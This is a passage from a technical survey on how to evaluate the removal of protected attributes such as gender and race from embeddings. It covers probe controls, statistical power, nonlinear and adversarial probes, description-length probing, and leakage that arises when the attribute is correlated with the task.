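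Similar controls are used for other nuisance variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's internal state whether the model will recover the right answer. A probe could partly predict this from the state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were not just detecting position.

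*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks look nothing like language, because a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best model only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a bigger problem for debiasing. It finds that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the vectors come from a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. An eraser that damages the vectors may therefore lower the control score too, in which case selectivity before and after debiasing is not comparable. Reporting both the task and control scores is better than reporting only the difference.

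The spread of the control scores also matters, because a three-point lead over a single control run could be large or negligible depending on that spread. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with two controls, random labels and random directions, and finds that the controls differ more in spread than in average.

Comparing against an untrained encoder tests a different hypothesis, that training made the label no easier to read. When Hewitt and Liang left the ELMo layers that combine information across words untrained, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on part of speech, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Random layers pass on much of their input, so if a biography contains "she", an untrained encoder will probably reveal gender too. A debiased encoder that only matches the untrained one therefore still leaks gender, so the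 target remains chance accuracy.

### Error bars

For $n$ independent test items and an accuracy $a$, the usual 95% interval is $a \pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%. When people contribute several items each, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws people from the test set with replacement, keeps all the items of each person drawn, and recalculates the score. The interval is the middle 95% of these scores. He et al. used 1,000 resamples of people or patients in each test fold.

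Keeping the trained probes fixed leaves out the variation from retraining them. To include it, the evaluator has to retrain on resampled training data, drawing training and test people separately so that nobody ends up in both. Neural probes also need several random seeds, because their starting weights affect the result. A fully converged logistic regression with a penalty has only one solution, so changing its seed alone doesn't change the result. Using more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set, because the average over 20 seeds on the same 100 people still depends on those 100 people.

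### The smallest leakage a test could detect

A probe may fail to beat chance because it was tested on too few items. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the one-sided 5% level, a probe needs a true accuracy of about $0.5 + 1.24/\sqrt{N}$ on balanced groups, where $N$ is the number of independent test items. That is 62.4% for 100 items, 53.9% for 1,000 and 51.2% for 10,000.

The probe's true accuracy also depends on how much training data it had. For bell-shaped groups a distance $D$ apart in $d$ dimensions, Ramdas and colleagues use a formula that gives an expected accuracy of

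$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(nD^2)}}\right)$$

after training on $n$ items per group. With unlimited data this is the $\Phi(D/2)$ of the earlier distance table. For $D = 0.5$ and 768 dimensions, it gives:

| Training items per group | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 53.7% |
| 10,000 | 57.8% |
| Unlimited | 59.9% |

With 1,000 training items per group and 1,000 test items in total, the evaluator would miss this leakage about one time in four. To report a null result fairly, the evaluator would say that the test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough for an ideal linear probe to reach 60% accuracy. Even the 80% figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes a known covariance matrix, which a real probe has to estimate.

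Testing the group averages directly takes less data than using a classifier. A classifier requires about 2.5 times as many items as the best possible test, according to Ramdas and colleagues' approximations for weak signals. Equal averages are also exactly what linear guardedness requires. Hotelling's test, the classical choice, loses almost all its power when the number of dimensions approaches the number of items, so embeddings usually need one of its high-dimensional replacements. However, a difference in averages is a poor guide to how accurately anyone could guess a person's group.

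He et al. set a detection margin before their main experiment. They shuffled the sensitive attribute among training items with the same task label and retrained the probes on the erased vectors. The margin was the amount by which the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUROCs exceeded 0.5, with a minimum of 0.02. It was 0.023 for face photographs and 0.0785 for chest X-rays, where some combinations of labels were rare. The X-ray margin comes from only 20 shuffles, so it depends on the one or two highest scores.

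Leakage must exceed such a margin to be detected reliably. If the true AUROC is exactly at the margin, random error puts the measured value below it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the leakage must be about 1.4 times the margin if the errors are roughly normal, which for the X-rays means an AUROC of about 0.61.

When the formulas seem unreliable, an evaluator can estimate the test's detection limit by adding a known difference between groups. The evaluator shuffles the labels to remove any real link to the vectors, shifts one group's vectors by a distance $D$ in a random direction, and runs the full test on many datasets made this way. The detection limit for those vectors is the smallest shift that the test detects in 80% of runs. This limit applies only to differences in the group averages.

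## Testing with nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can perfectly separate two groups that have the same average vector, even though no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average (0, 0), so a logistic regression gives everyone the same score and LEACE leaves every point where it is. The best straight cut separates one corner from the other three and classifies 75% correctly, while k-means puts two neighbouring corners in each cluster and scores 50%. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a probe that uses this product can classify everyone correctly.

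Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive-or, because a person is a man when exactly one of the two coordinates is positive. A neural network with one hidden layer can learn it. If one hidden unit computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$, their sum is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. Real embeddings must also contain some nonlinear pattern, since a small network could still predict gender with about 85% accuracy after INLP.

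A difference in spread can have the same effect. Suppose both groups are normally distributed around the same centre in 768 uncorrelated dimensions, with a standard deviation in each dimension of 1 for men and 1.1 for women. The squared length of a vector then averages 768 for men and about 929 for women, with standard deviations of about 39 and 47, so a threshold on length alone classifies 97% of vectors correctly. In real representations, correlations between dimensions weaken this effect, but giving the probe each vector's length as an extra input adds almost no computation.

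### The adversary as judge

Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known experiment on how a nonlinear test can give misleading results. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs one vector. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer, took that vector as input. One predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The other was an adversary trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age.

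They call the new classifier, trained afterwards, the "attacker". Using the same tweets for the encoder and the attacker makes the attribute as hard as possible to detect, because the encoder was already trained to hide it on those tweets. The table reports an adversary accuracy of 49% as 51%, because reversing the classifier's answers would make it right 51% of the time.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training |
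|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The gender result is the most striking because the adversary was almost at chance, yet adversarial training had lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The encoder is trained only against the current adversary, which must be continually updated as the vectors change. A new classifier can be trained to convergence because the vectors are then fixed.

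The attackers' average accuracy was 56%, but some tweets were much easier to classify. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random seeds and looked for tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. They found 946 among the 10,000 development tweets, and the attackers were right about 776 of them, or 82%. The debiased vectors therefore still revealed the race label fairly reliably for roughly a tenth of the tweets.

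Stronger adversaries only sometimes reduced leakage. Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 reduced leakage of gender but not of race. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also found leakage in the tweets used to train the encoder. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets could predict the attributes on the other 10% with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder hadn't merely memorised how to clean its training data.

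In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the attackers had learned. They repeated the gender and age experiments with 10,000 test tweets by people not in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still above chance. They then applied the same attackers to tweets from two other collections and to blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Nearly all the scores were within three points of 50%, although age on blogs reached 55.1%.

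Attackers trained on an encoder that had not undergone adversarial training did no better on new text. Their accuracy for age was 67.9% on the original corpus and at most 51.0% on other text. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one collection of tweets, which would not bias the model's decisions on new tweets. They say this does not affect the 2018 paper's main finding that adversarial training doesn't always remove bias.

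The criticism is fair for gender and age, but it doesn't show that the vectors of new texts carry no information about either. Barrett and colleagues reused old attackers instead of training new ones on each collection, and hotel reviews may reveal gender through different clues than tweets do. One of their new Twitter samples has only 100 authors, so the standard error could be as large as 5 points. They also didn't retest race, for which the 2018 attacker had reached 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training hadn't used. An evaluator who has several collections should report both how well an old probe transfers to each and how well a new probe trained on each performs.

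Neither paper gives a reason to trust the adversary's own score. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that it "cannot be trusted" without an external classifier, and the same caution applies to any probe or statistic that the debiasing method optimises against. For example, some erasers minimise a measure of dependence built from a Gaussian kernel. An SVM with the same kind of kernel is a natural test, but it shouldn't be the only one, because it detects patterns much like those the eraser was trained to remove.

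### Choosing a set of probes

A single nonlinear probe can miss group information that is still present, just because the probe is hard to train. Akbari and colleagues saw this when they tried to erase gender from biographies with a simplified version of Obliviator that used a single encoder with four hidden layers. Neural-network probes scored at chance, but an SVM with an RBF kernel predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the dimension of the vectors, new neural probes did about as well as the SVM.

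Their standard test therefore uses ten runs, three of a neural network with two hidden layers and seven of an SVM with different settings, and reports the highest accuracy. A reasonable set for a new evaluation would be:

- **Neural networks** with one, two and five hidden layers, each trained from at least three random starts.
- **An SVM with an RBF kernel**, over a grid of kernel widths and penalties.
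- **Nearest neighbours**, which predicts an item's group from the groups of the closest training items, with several neighbourhood sizes.
- **A random forest**, and a second round of all the probes after reducing the dimension of the vectors.

The evaluator has to tune every probe on the erased vectors, since settings that worked on the original vectors may fail on the erased ones. Kernel width is the easiest setting to get wrong. The RBF kernel scores the similarity of two vectors as $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$, and Akbari and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 10. On 768 uncorrelated dimensions with variance one, two random vectors have a squared distance of about 1,536. Even $\gamma = 0.5$ makes the similarity of any two different vectors practically zero, so the SVM does no better than chance. A safer grid is centered on one divided by the median squared distance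 and includes several multiples above and below it.

Reporting only the strongest of many probes raises the accuracy expected by chance. If ten independent probes have chance-level accuracy, the best of them will score about 52.4% on average on 1,000 balanced test items. Choosing the strongest probe on validation items and scoring only that one on the test items avoids this. If the probe is chosen on the test items instead, the permutation test has to repeat the search over all the probes for every shuffle.

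An evaluator also needs evidence that the probes could have found a nonlinear pattern. One way to get it is to measure the detection limit again, adding an exclusive-or pattern of size $D$ instead of shifting one group. The evaluator shuffles the group labels, picks two random directions $u$ and $v$, and gives each item a random sign $s$. The evaluator then adds $sD(u+v)$ to women's vectors and $sD(u-v)$ to men's, which leaves the expected group averages equal.

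A probe's training accuracy can also help show whether erasure worked, if the probe isn't too flexible. Akbari and colleagues tracked a probe with five hidden layers as Obliviator erased gender, and its accuracy fell almost to chance even on its training data. This is stronger evidence of erasure than a low test score, which could come from overfitting. But they point out that a sufficiently flexible probe can fit almost any finite set of points in many dimensions, so high training accuracy wouldn't prove that erasure had failed.

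### Recent erasers under several probes

Simai and colleagues tested their conditional autoencoder on BERT vectors with three kinds of probe besides the five-layer network in their main results. They used three restarts of a four-layer network, an SVM with seven settings, and nearest neighbours with two settings. Each cell gives accuracy on the protected attribute, followed by accuracy on the task.

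| Probe | Biographies (gender / profession) | Tweets (race / mention) | Tweets (race / sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% / 73.3% | 52.9% / 69.1% | 64.1% / 67.2% |
| RBF SVM | 54.3% / 75.4% | 56.0% / 70.7% | 63.8% / 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% / 74.8% | 57.3% / 70.3% | 62.4% / 62.1% |

Nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three probes, found the most leakage in two of the three datasets. On the mention data it scored 7.2 points above the baseline, while the network scored only 2.8 points above it, so using only the network would have missed more than half of the measured leakage. On the biographies the strongest probe scored 3.1 points above the baseline, so a small leak remained.

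On the biographies, erasure caused a modest drop in profession accuracy, 5 to 7 points depending on the probe, from the 80.5% that Simai and colleagues report for the original BERT vectors. Other language models gave different trade-offs. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, profession accuracy stayed at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%, more than nine points above the baseline.

A permutation test also detected race information left in the erased vectors. Simai and colleagues measured the dependence between the vectors and race on 20 separate samples, with a 5% significance level. If race were completely gone, about one sample in 20 should be significant by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample none were, but with 5,000 tweets 13 were on the mention data and 10 on the sentiment data. The test uses the same kind of kernel measure that the autoencoder learns to minimise, so if anything it favours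 the autoencoder. The remaining dependence is weak, but an organisation with thousands of labelled tweets could detect it.

The main results are also somewhat optimistic, because Simai and colleagues train each method with five random seeds and report the seed with the best trade-off. They do this for every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but someone who trains the eraser once should expect a slightly worse result.

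Obliviator, the earlier standard, kept 61% profession accuracy on BERT biographies at about 56% gender accuracy, but only when it had the profession labels in training. Without them, Simai and colleagues found, it kept only about 56%. These figures come from a competitor, but one that followed Obliviator's own test procedure. Akbari and colleagues found a much smaller loss on DeepMoji vectors of tweets with balanced race and sentiment, where lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

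Obliviator takes longest to remove the last few points of leakage. On BERT biographies without profession labels, it took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender predictions from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. A developer who relies on a weak probe would probably stop too early and skip most of that final stage.

LEOPARD, introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), shows the trade-off in a simpler form. It projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make their whole distribution, not just their average, as similar as possible across groups. Its stronger version applies LEACE first. With 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, gender accuracy on the biographies was 54.1%, close to the 53.5% baseline, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy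 was 65.5%. Going from 150 dimensions to 50 therefore lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4 points.

LEOPARD's leakage figures come from a weaker test. Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs of scikit-learn neural networks, while the other two papers used the strongest run. LEOPARD's 55.9% therefore can't be compared directly with the autoencoder's 56%, and a wider set of probes would probably find more gender information in LEOPARD's vectors.

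### How strong the probe should be

Researchers disagree about how strong a probe evaluators should use. Simai and colleagues argue that a weak probe underestimates leakage and makes an eraser look better than it is. They note that much of the earlier work used scikit-learn's default network, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units. Others worry that a very strong probe finds information that no realistic user of the vectors could extract, or memorises its training data. Scoring the probe on people outside its training data deals with memorisation, but doesn't settle whether information that is hard to extract should count as leakage.

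A probe's failure to recover the group doesn't always show that the information is gone. An encrypted biography still contains everything the original did, since anyone with the key can read it, but a probe trained on encrypted texts would do no better than guessing. In the same way, an eraser that only scrambles the vectors could make every probe in the set fail while removing nothing. Akbari and colleagues raise a similar concern about shuffling points between groups, which someone may be able to reverse. Saillenfest and Lemberger make this objection to FaRM and its successor KRaM, which learn functions that are invertible in principle and become nearly non-invertible only through training.

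In an experiment on toxic prompts, Simai and colleagues showed that this can matter in practice. They altered vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B with MiMiC, a method that matches the mean and covariance of two groups. New probes then predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as the prompt's topic alone would allow. But MiMiC's formula has an inverse, and after the researchers applied it, new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the unaltered vectors. The probes trained on the altered vectors hadn't learned to undo the change, although in principle they could have.

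How strong a probe to use therefore depends on who will have the vectors. If a company keeps them and only trains logistic regressions on them, information that takes a five-layer network to extract is unlikely to affect its decisions. If it publishes them, it has to expect that others will have better probes, more labelled examples and the eraser's code, so the evaluator should report the strongest probe's result and also try to reverse the eraser. Reporting results for linear, shallow and deep probes separately lets readers find the one that applies to their use.

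### The cost of learning the label

Minimum-description-length probing measures how much effort a probe needs to reach a given performance, which removes the need to choose between a weak and a strong probe. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, who use Voita and Titov's (2020) version, explain that a larger description length means more effort. A debiased representation should therefore have a large description length for the protected attribute and a small one for the task.

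The usual way to calculate it is to imagine sending the group labels to someone who already has the vectors. The sender divides the items into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$ and sends the labels in the first block without any help from the vectors, at one bit each for two groups. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The probe gives a probability for every label in the next block, and a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For $K$ groups, the total is

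$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \sum_{j \in B_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid x_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the group of item $j$, $x_j$ is its vector and $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

For example, a dataset might contain 800 people in two equal groups, with two sets of vectors representing them. On the easy vectors, a probe reaches 90% accuracy after training on 100 labels. On the hard vectors, its accuracy is 60% after 100 labels, 75% after 200 and 90% after 400. If the probe gives each prediction a probability equal to its accuracy, encoding a label takes an average of 0.469 bits at 90% accuracy, 0.811 at 75% and 0.971 at 60%.

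| Labels sent | Bits, easy vectors | Bits, hard vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 47 | 97 |
| 201–400 | 94 | 162 |
| 401–800 | 188 | 188 |
| Total | 428 | 547 |

The final probes would be equally accurate on both sets of vectors. The description length is larger for the hard vectors because the probe needed more labelled people before it worked well. For vectors without any group information, the description length would be about 800 bits. An attacker with only 100 labelled people would learn a lot from the easy vectors and almost nothing from the hard ones.

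Accuracy and description length can rank erasers differently. Saillenfest and Lemberger report both for gender in the BERT biographies, with the description length in thousands of bits:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 192.2 |

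Of the four erasers, FaRM looks best by description length and worst by accuracy. One possible reason is that a probe learns slowly from FaRM's vectors but eventually becomes more accurate. Another is that description length depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. A probe that gives every prediction a probability of 90% but is right only 54% of the time needs about 1.6 bits per label, more than the one bit needed without the vectors.

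The dataset that Saillenfest and Lemberger used has about 176,000 tweets with two equally common race labels, so a code that ignored the vectors would need at most one bit per label, or 176,000 bits. They report between 309,000 and 336,000 bits after erasure. Those lengths can't measure how much information about race is left, and overconfident probes are a likely cause of the excess. An evaluator should report bits per label, run the same calculation on shuffled labels for comparison, and use validation items to stop each probe before it becomes overconfident.

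## When the group is correlated with the task

Most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, so a vector that encodes a person's occupation also reveals something about their gender. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested erasers on BERT vectors of online biographies from these two occupations. Their test set contains:

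| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 4,304 | 434 |
| Surgeons | 504 | 2,894 |

Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right for 88.5% of these people, compared with 59% for always guessing "woman". A gender probe with 88% accuracy may therefore be detecting only occupation, which the vectors are supposed to encode.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that debiasing worked when much of the group information remains. After LEACE, a linear probe for gender had a balanced accuracy below 55% on the biographies as a whole. But when Pont and Garth trained separate linear probes for gender on the surgeons and the nurses, the two together reached a balanced accuracy of 97.5%, close to the 99.3% on the original vectors. A linear probe's accuracy at telling surgeons from nurses fell from 96.8% to 76.6%. LEACE had damaged the occupation information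 that users of the vectors need and left nearly all the gender information within each occupation.

### Why a probe uses the task

A probe for gender will use occupation if that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may do so even when other features already separate women from men perfectly, so that occupation can't improve its accuracy.

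Their proof is about max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest point. Suppose each vector has a gender coordinate and an occupation coordinate. Female nurses are at (1, 1), male surgeons at (−1, −1), female surgeons at (3, −1) and male nurses at (−3, 1). A boundary that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone's gender correctly, and the nearest points are 1 unit away. Tilting the boundary by 45 degrees, so that both coordinates count equally, still classifies everyone correctly but puts all four points about 1.41 units away. The max-margin classifier therefore gives occupation as much weight as gender, although this corrects no errors.

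The general argument tilts the gender-only boundary by a small angle $\theta$. If a point is $m_g$ from that boundary, and the occupation features put it $m_o$ on the correct side, its new distance is

$$m(\theta) = m_g \cos\theta + m_o \sin\theta.$$

For small angles, the cosine term reduces the point's distance from the boundary by about $m_g\theta^2/2$, while the sine term increases it by about $m_o\theta$. The increase is larger as long as $m_o$ is positive. Points further from the boundary may have a negative $m_o$, but if the tilt is small enough, they stay further away than the closest point. A small enough tilt therefore always increases the smallest distance.

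This assumes that the encoder is frozen, gender and occupation occupy separate dimensions, the gender features separate the groups perfectly, and the boundary passes through the origin. It also assumes that the occupation features put every point nearest to the gender-only boundary on the correct side. In the example, the last assumption would fail if female surgeons were at (1, −1), as close to the boundary as the female nurses. The fewer female surgeons and male nurses there are, the less likely one of them is to be among the nearest points.

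Real probes rarely meet these conditions exactly. Logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution only on separable data, without regularization and after very long training. But when the groups overlap, occupation usually makes the probe more accurate, so the practical conclusion is the same.

Kumar and colleagues also tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nobody", which are common in contradictions. They trained the model only on examples without these words, so encoding them would not have helped it in training. A new probe for negation was right about 50% of the time when contradiction and negation were unrelated in the probe's data. Its accuracy rose as the two labels agreed more often, evidently because the probe was detecting contradiction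 and using it to predict negation.

Debiasing methods that rely on a probe have the same problem. If INLP's gender classifier uses occupation, the direction INLP deletes will partly encode occupation. Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on task classifiers trained on examples from only one group. These classifiers had no reason to use the attribute, so INLP should not have affected their accuracy. The tests used two sets of tweets, one labelled for race and sentiment, the other for gender and whether the tweet mentioned another user. On both, task accuracy fell below 60% whenever the two labels were correlated. The task classifiers' weights were frozen, however, so they could also have failed because the vectors had moved.

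Stopping INLP early didn't solve this. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. When the two labels agreed 80% of the time, partial removal made the classifier depend more on length. At the point where task accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than before INLP.

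Adversarial training gave an ambiguous result on the contradiction task. The probe's accuracy at detecting negation fell only to about the rate at which the contradiction and negation labels agreed. Vectors with no negation features would have given the same accuracy, since contradiction alone predicts negation that well. Vectors that still contained negation features could also have given it, and a separate test found that the task classifier still relied on negation. The experiments used only 10,000 examples for each real dataset and three random seeds, but the ambiguity would exist on any dataset.

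### The ceiling for guessing from the task label

He and colleagues split what an attacker can infer into two parts. Imputation is guessing the attribute from the task label, which an attacker can do without the vectors. Conditional leakage is what the attacker can learn about the attribute from the vectors among people with the same task label.

Let $\pi_1$ be the share of women who are nurses, $\pi_0$ the share of men who are nurses, and $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$ the association between gender and occupation. To get the AUROC of occupation as a clue to gender, pick a woman and a man at random. Occupation ranks them correctly if she is a nurse and he is a surgeon, and wrongly if it is the other way round. If they have the same occupation, the pair counts as half correct. The probability of a correct ranking minus the probability of a wrong one is

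$$\pi_1(1-\pi_0) - (1-\pi_1)\pi_0 = \pi_1 - \pi_0 = \beta,$$

so the AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}$. If $\beta$ is negative, the attacker reverses the ranking, which gives a ceiling of

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

In the biographies, 89.5% of the women and 13.0% of the men are nurses. The association is 0.765, and the ceiling is about 0.88.

If the vectors contain nothing about gender beyond occupation, no probe can exceed this ceiling, however flexible. An AUROC clearly above it proves conditional leakage. An AUROC below it doesn't rule leakage out, because the probe may miss some of the information about occupation while picking up information about gender within each occupation.

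The same ceiling applies to balanced accuracy, because a yes-or-no guess has the same AUROC and balanced accuracy. Pont and Garth pool surgeons and nurses when they calculate balanced accuracy on the biographies, so occupation could raise the score. But occupation alone would reach only 88.2%, so it can't account for the 97.5% result.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

An eraser can equalise women and men overall while separating them within each occupation. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. The first coordinate is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. The women's average is (0.8, 1) and the men's is (−0.8, −1).

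LEACE removes the direction joining these averages while moving the vectors as little as possible. In this example, it sets the gender coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.8 times the original gender coordinate from the occupation coordinate. The last column of the table shows results for a task-conditional eraser, which removes only gender differences within occupations.

| | Original vector | After LEACE | After task-conditional erasure |
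|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Male nurses | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |

After LEACE, women and men both average zero, so by the equal-means theorem a logistic regression for gender gives everyone the same score. But among nurses, all the women are at 0.2 and all the men at 1.8. LEACE has also moved the typical nurse and the typical surgeon close together, at 0.2 and −0.2. In noisy real data, these two groups would overlap, making a linear probe for occupation less accurate.

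The conflict doesn't depend on how LEACE works. Take any linear score $s$, and suppose it has the same average for female and male nurses, $g_1$, and the same average for female and male surgeons, $g_0$. That is guardedness within the task. The average score for a gender $z$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid z] = g_0 + \pi_z(g_1 - g_0),$$

and women and men differ by $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$. Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If gender and occupation are associated, $\beta$ isn't zero, so $g_1$ must equal $g_0$. No linear score can then differ on average between nurses and surgeons. An eraser can achieve both kinds of guardedness only by removing the linear task signal.

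The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. He et al. show that if the vectors are independent of gender but still carry any information about occupation, they must also carry some information about gender within at least one occupation. Perfect erasure by a method such as Obliviator would therefore still leave conditional leakage.

When gender and occupation are unrelated, both kinds of guardedness are possible, but one doesn't guarantee the other. On some axis, female nurses might score higher than male nurses, and female surgeons lower than male surgeons by the same amount. If each combination of gender and occupation has the same number of people, women and men have equal averages overall, so LEACE changes nothing, even though gender is easy to predict within each occupation.

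He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE for cases where the task may reveal the attribute. It estimates the direction in which the vectors vary with gender among nurses and, separately, among surgeons, then deletes both directions after the same rescaling that LEACE uses. With two task labels and two groups, it deletes at most two directions. Fitting it requires occupation and gender labels, but afterwards it applies the same formula to everyone, so it doesn't need a new person's occupation. The result is a linear version of equalised odds, the fairness criterion under which there is no TPR gap.

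### Chest X-rays

The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. A chest tube is not a demographic attribute, so the experiment tests the method but provides no evidence about race or gender in X-rays. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The association is therefore 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

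The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The attacker was a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
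| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The vectors altered by LEACE pass two common checks. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the eraser's fitting data, as it always does after LEACE, and the overall attack on new patients scores 0.804, below the ceiling. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack scores 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), which is above the detection threshold of 0.578 that He and colleagues had set.

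Relying on an overall test would also lead to choosing the wrong eraser. On that test, task-conditional LEACE appears leakier than LEACE, at 0.857 against 0.804, although the two leak almost equally within diagnoses. The difference comes from the link between tubes and collapsed lungs, which LEACE partly hides and task-conditional LEACE keeps. Keeping this link reduced the linear probe's loss on the medical task by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042.

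About 73% of LEACE's loss came from comparing patients with a tube to patients without one. After LEACE, the linear probe's AUROC for ranking collapsed lungs above images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61 for treated lungs, and from about 0.89 to about 0.81 for untreated ones. The typical cases had moved towards each other, like the female nurses and male surgeons in the example.

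For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a formula predicts this loss. If the task classes are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart within each group and $\beta$ is positive, the AUROC for these typical pairs falls from $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.77$, that is a fall from 0.92 to 0.63. Using only the original vectors, a version that allows for different distances in the two groups predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons between groups. The measured loss was 0.128. An organisation can therefore roughly estimate the loss from LEACE before applying it.

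The leakage within diagnoses is harder to measure than the narrow interval suggests. Each round of testing had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The within-diagnosis AUROC weights each diagnosis by its number of pairs, and the pairs between those 34 images and 3,174 others account for slightly more than half the weight. The validation data contained between one and nine such images, too few to choose the attacker by its performance within diagnoses, so He and colleagues chose it by its overall AUROC.

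A follow-up analysis fitted the erasers on the same vectors they altered, to separate the unavoidable conflict from estimation error. After LEACE, a logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, in line with the theory. Perhaps half of the linear attacker's advantage after LEACE in the main experiment therefore came from applying the eraser to new patients. Neither eraser prevented the neural network from predicting the group, and it still scored 0.740 and 0.655 within diagnoses.

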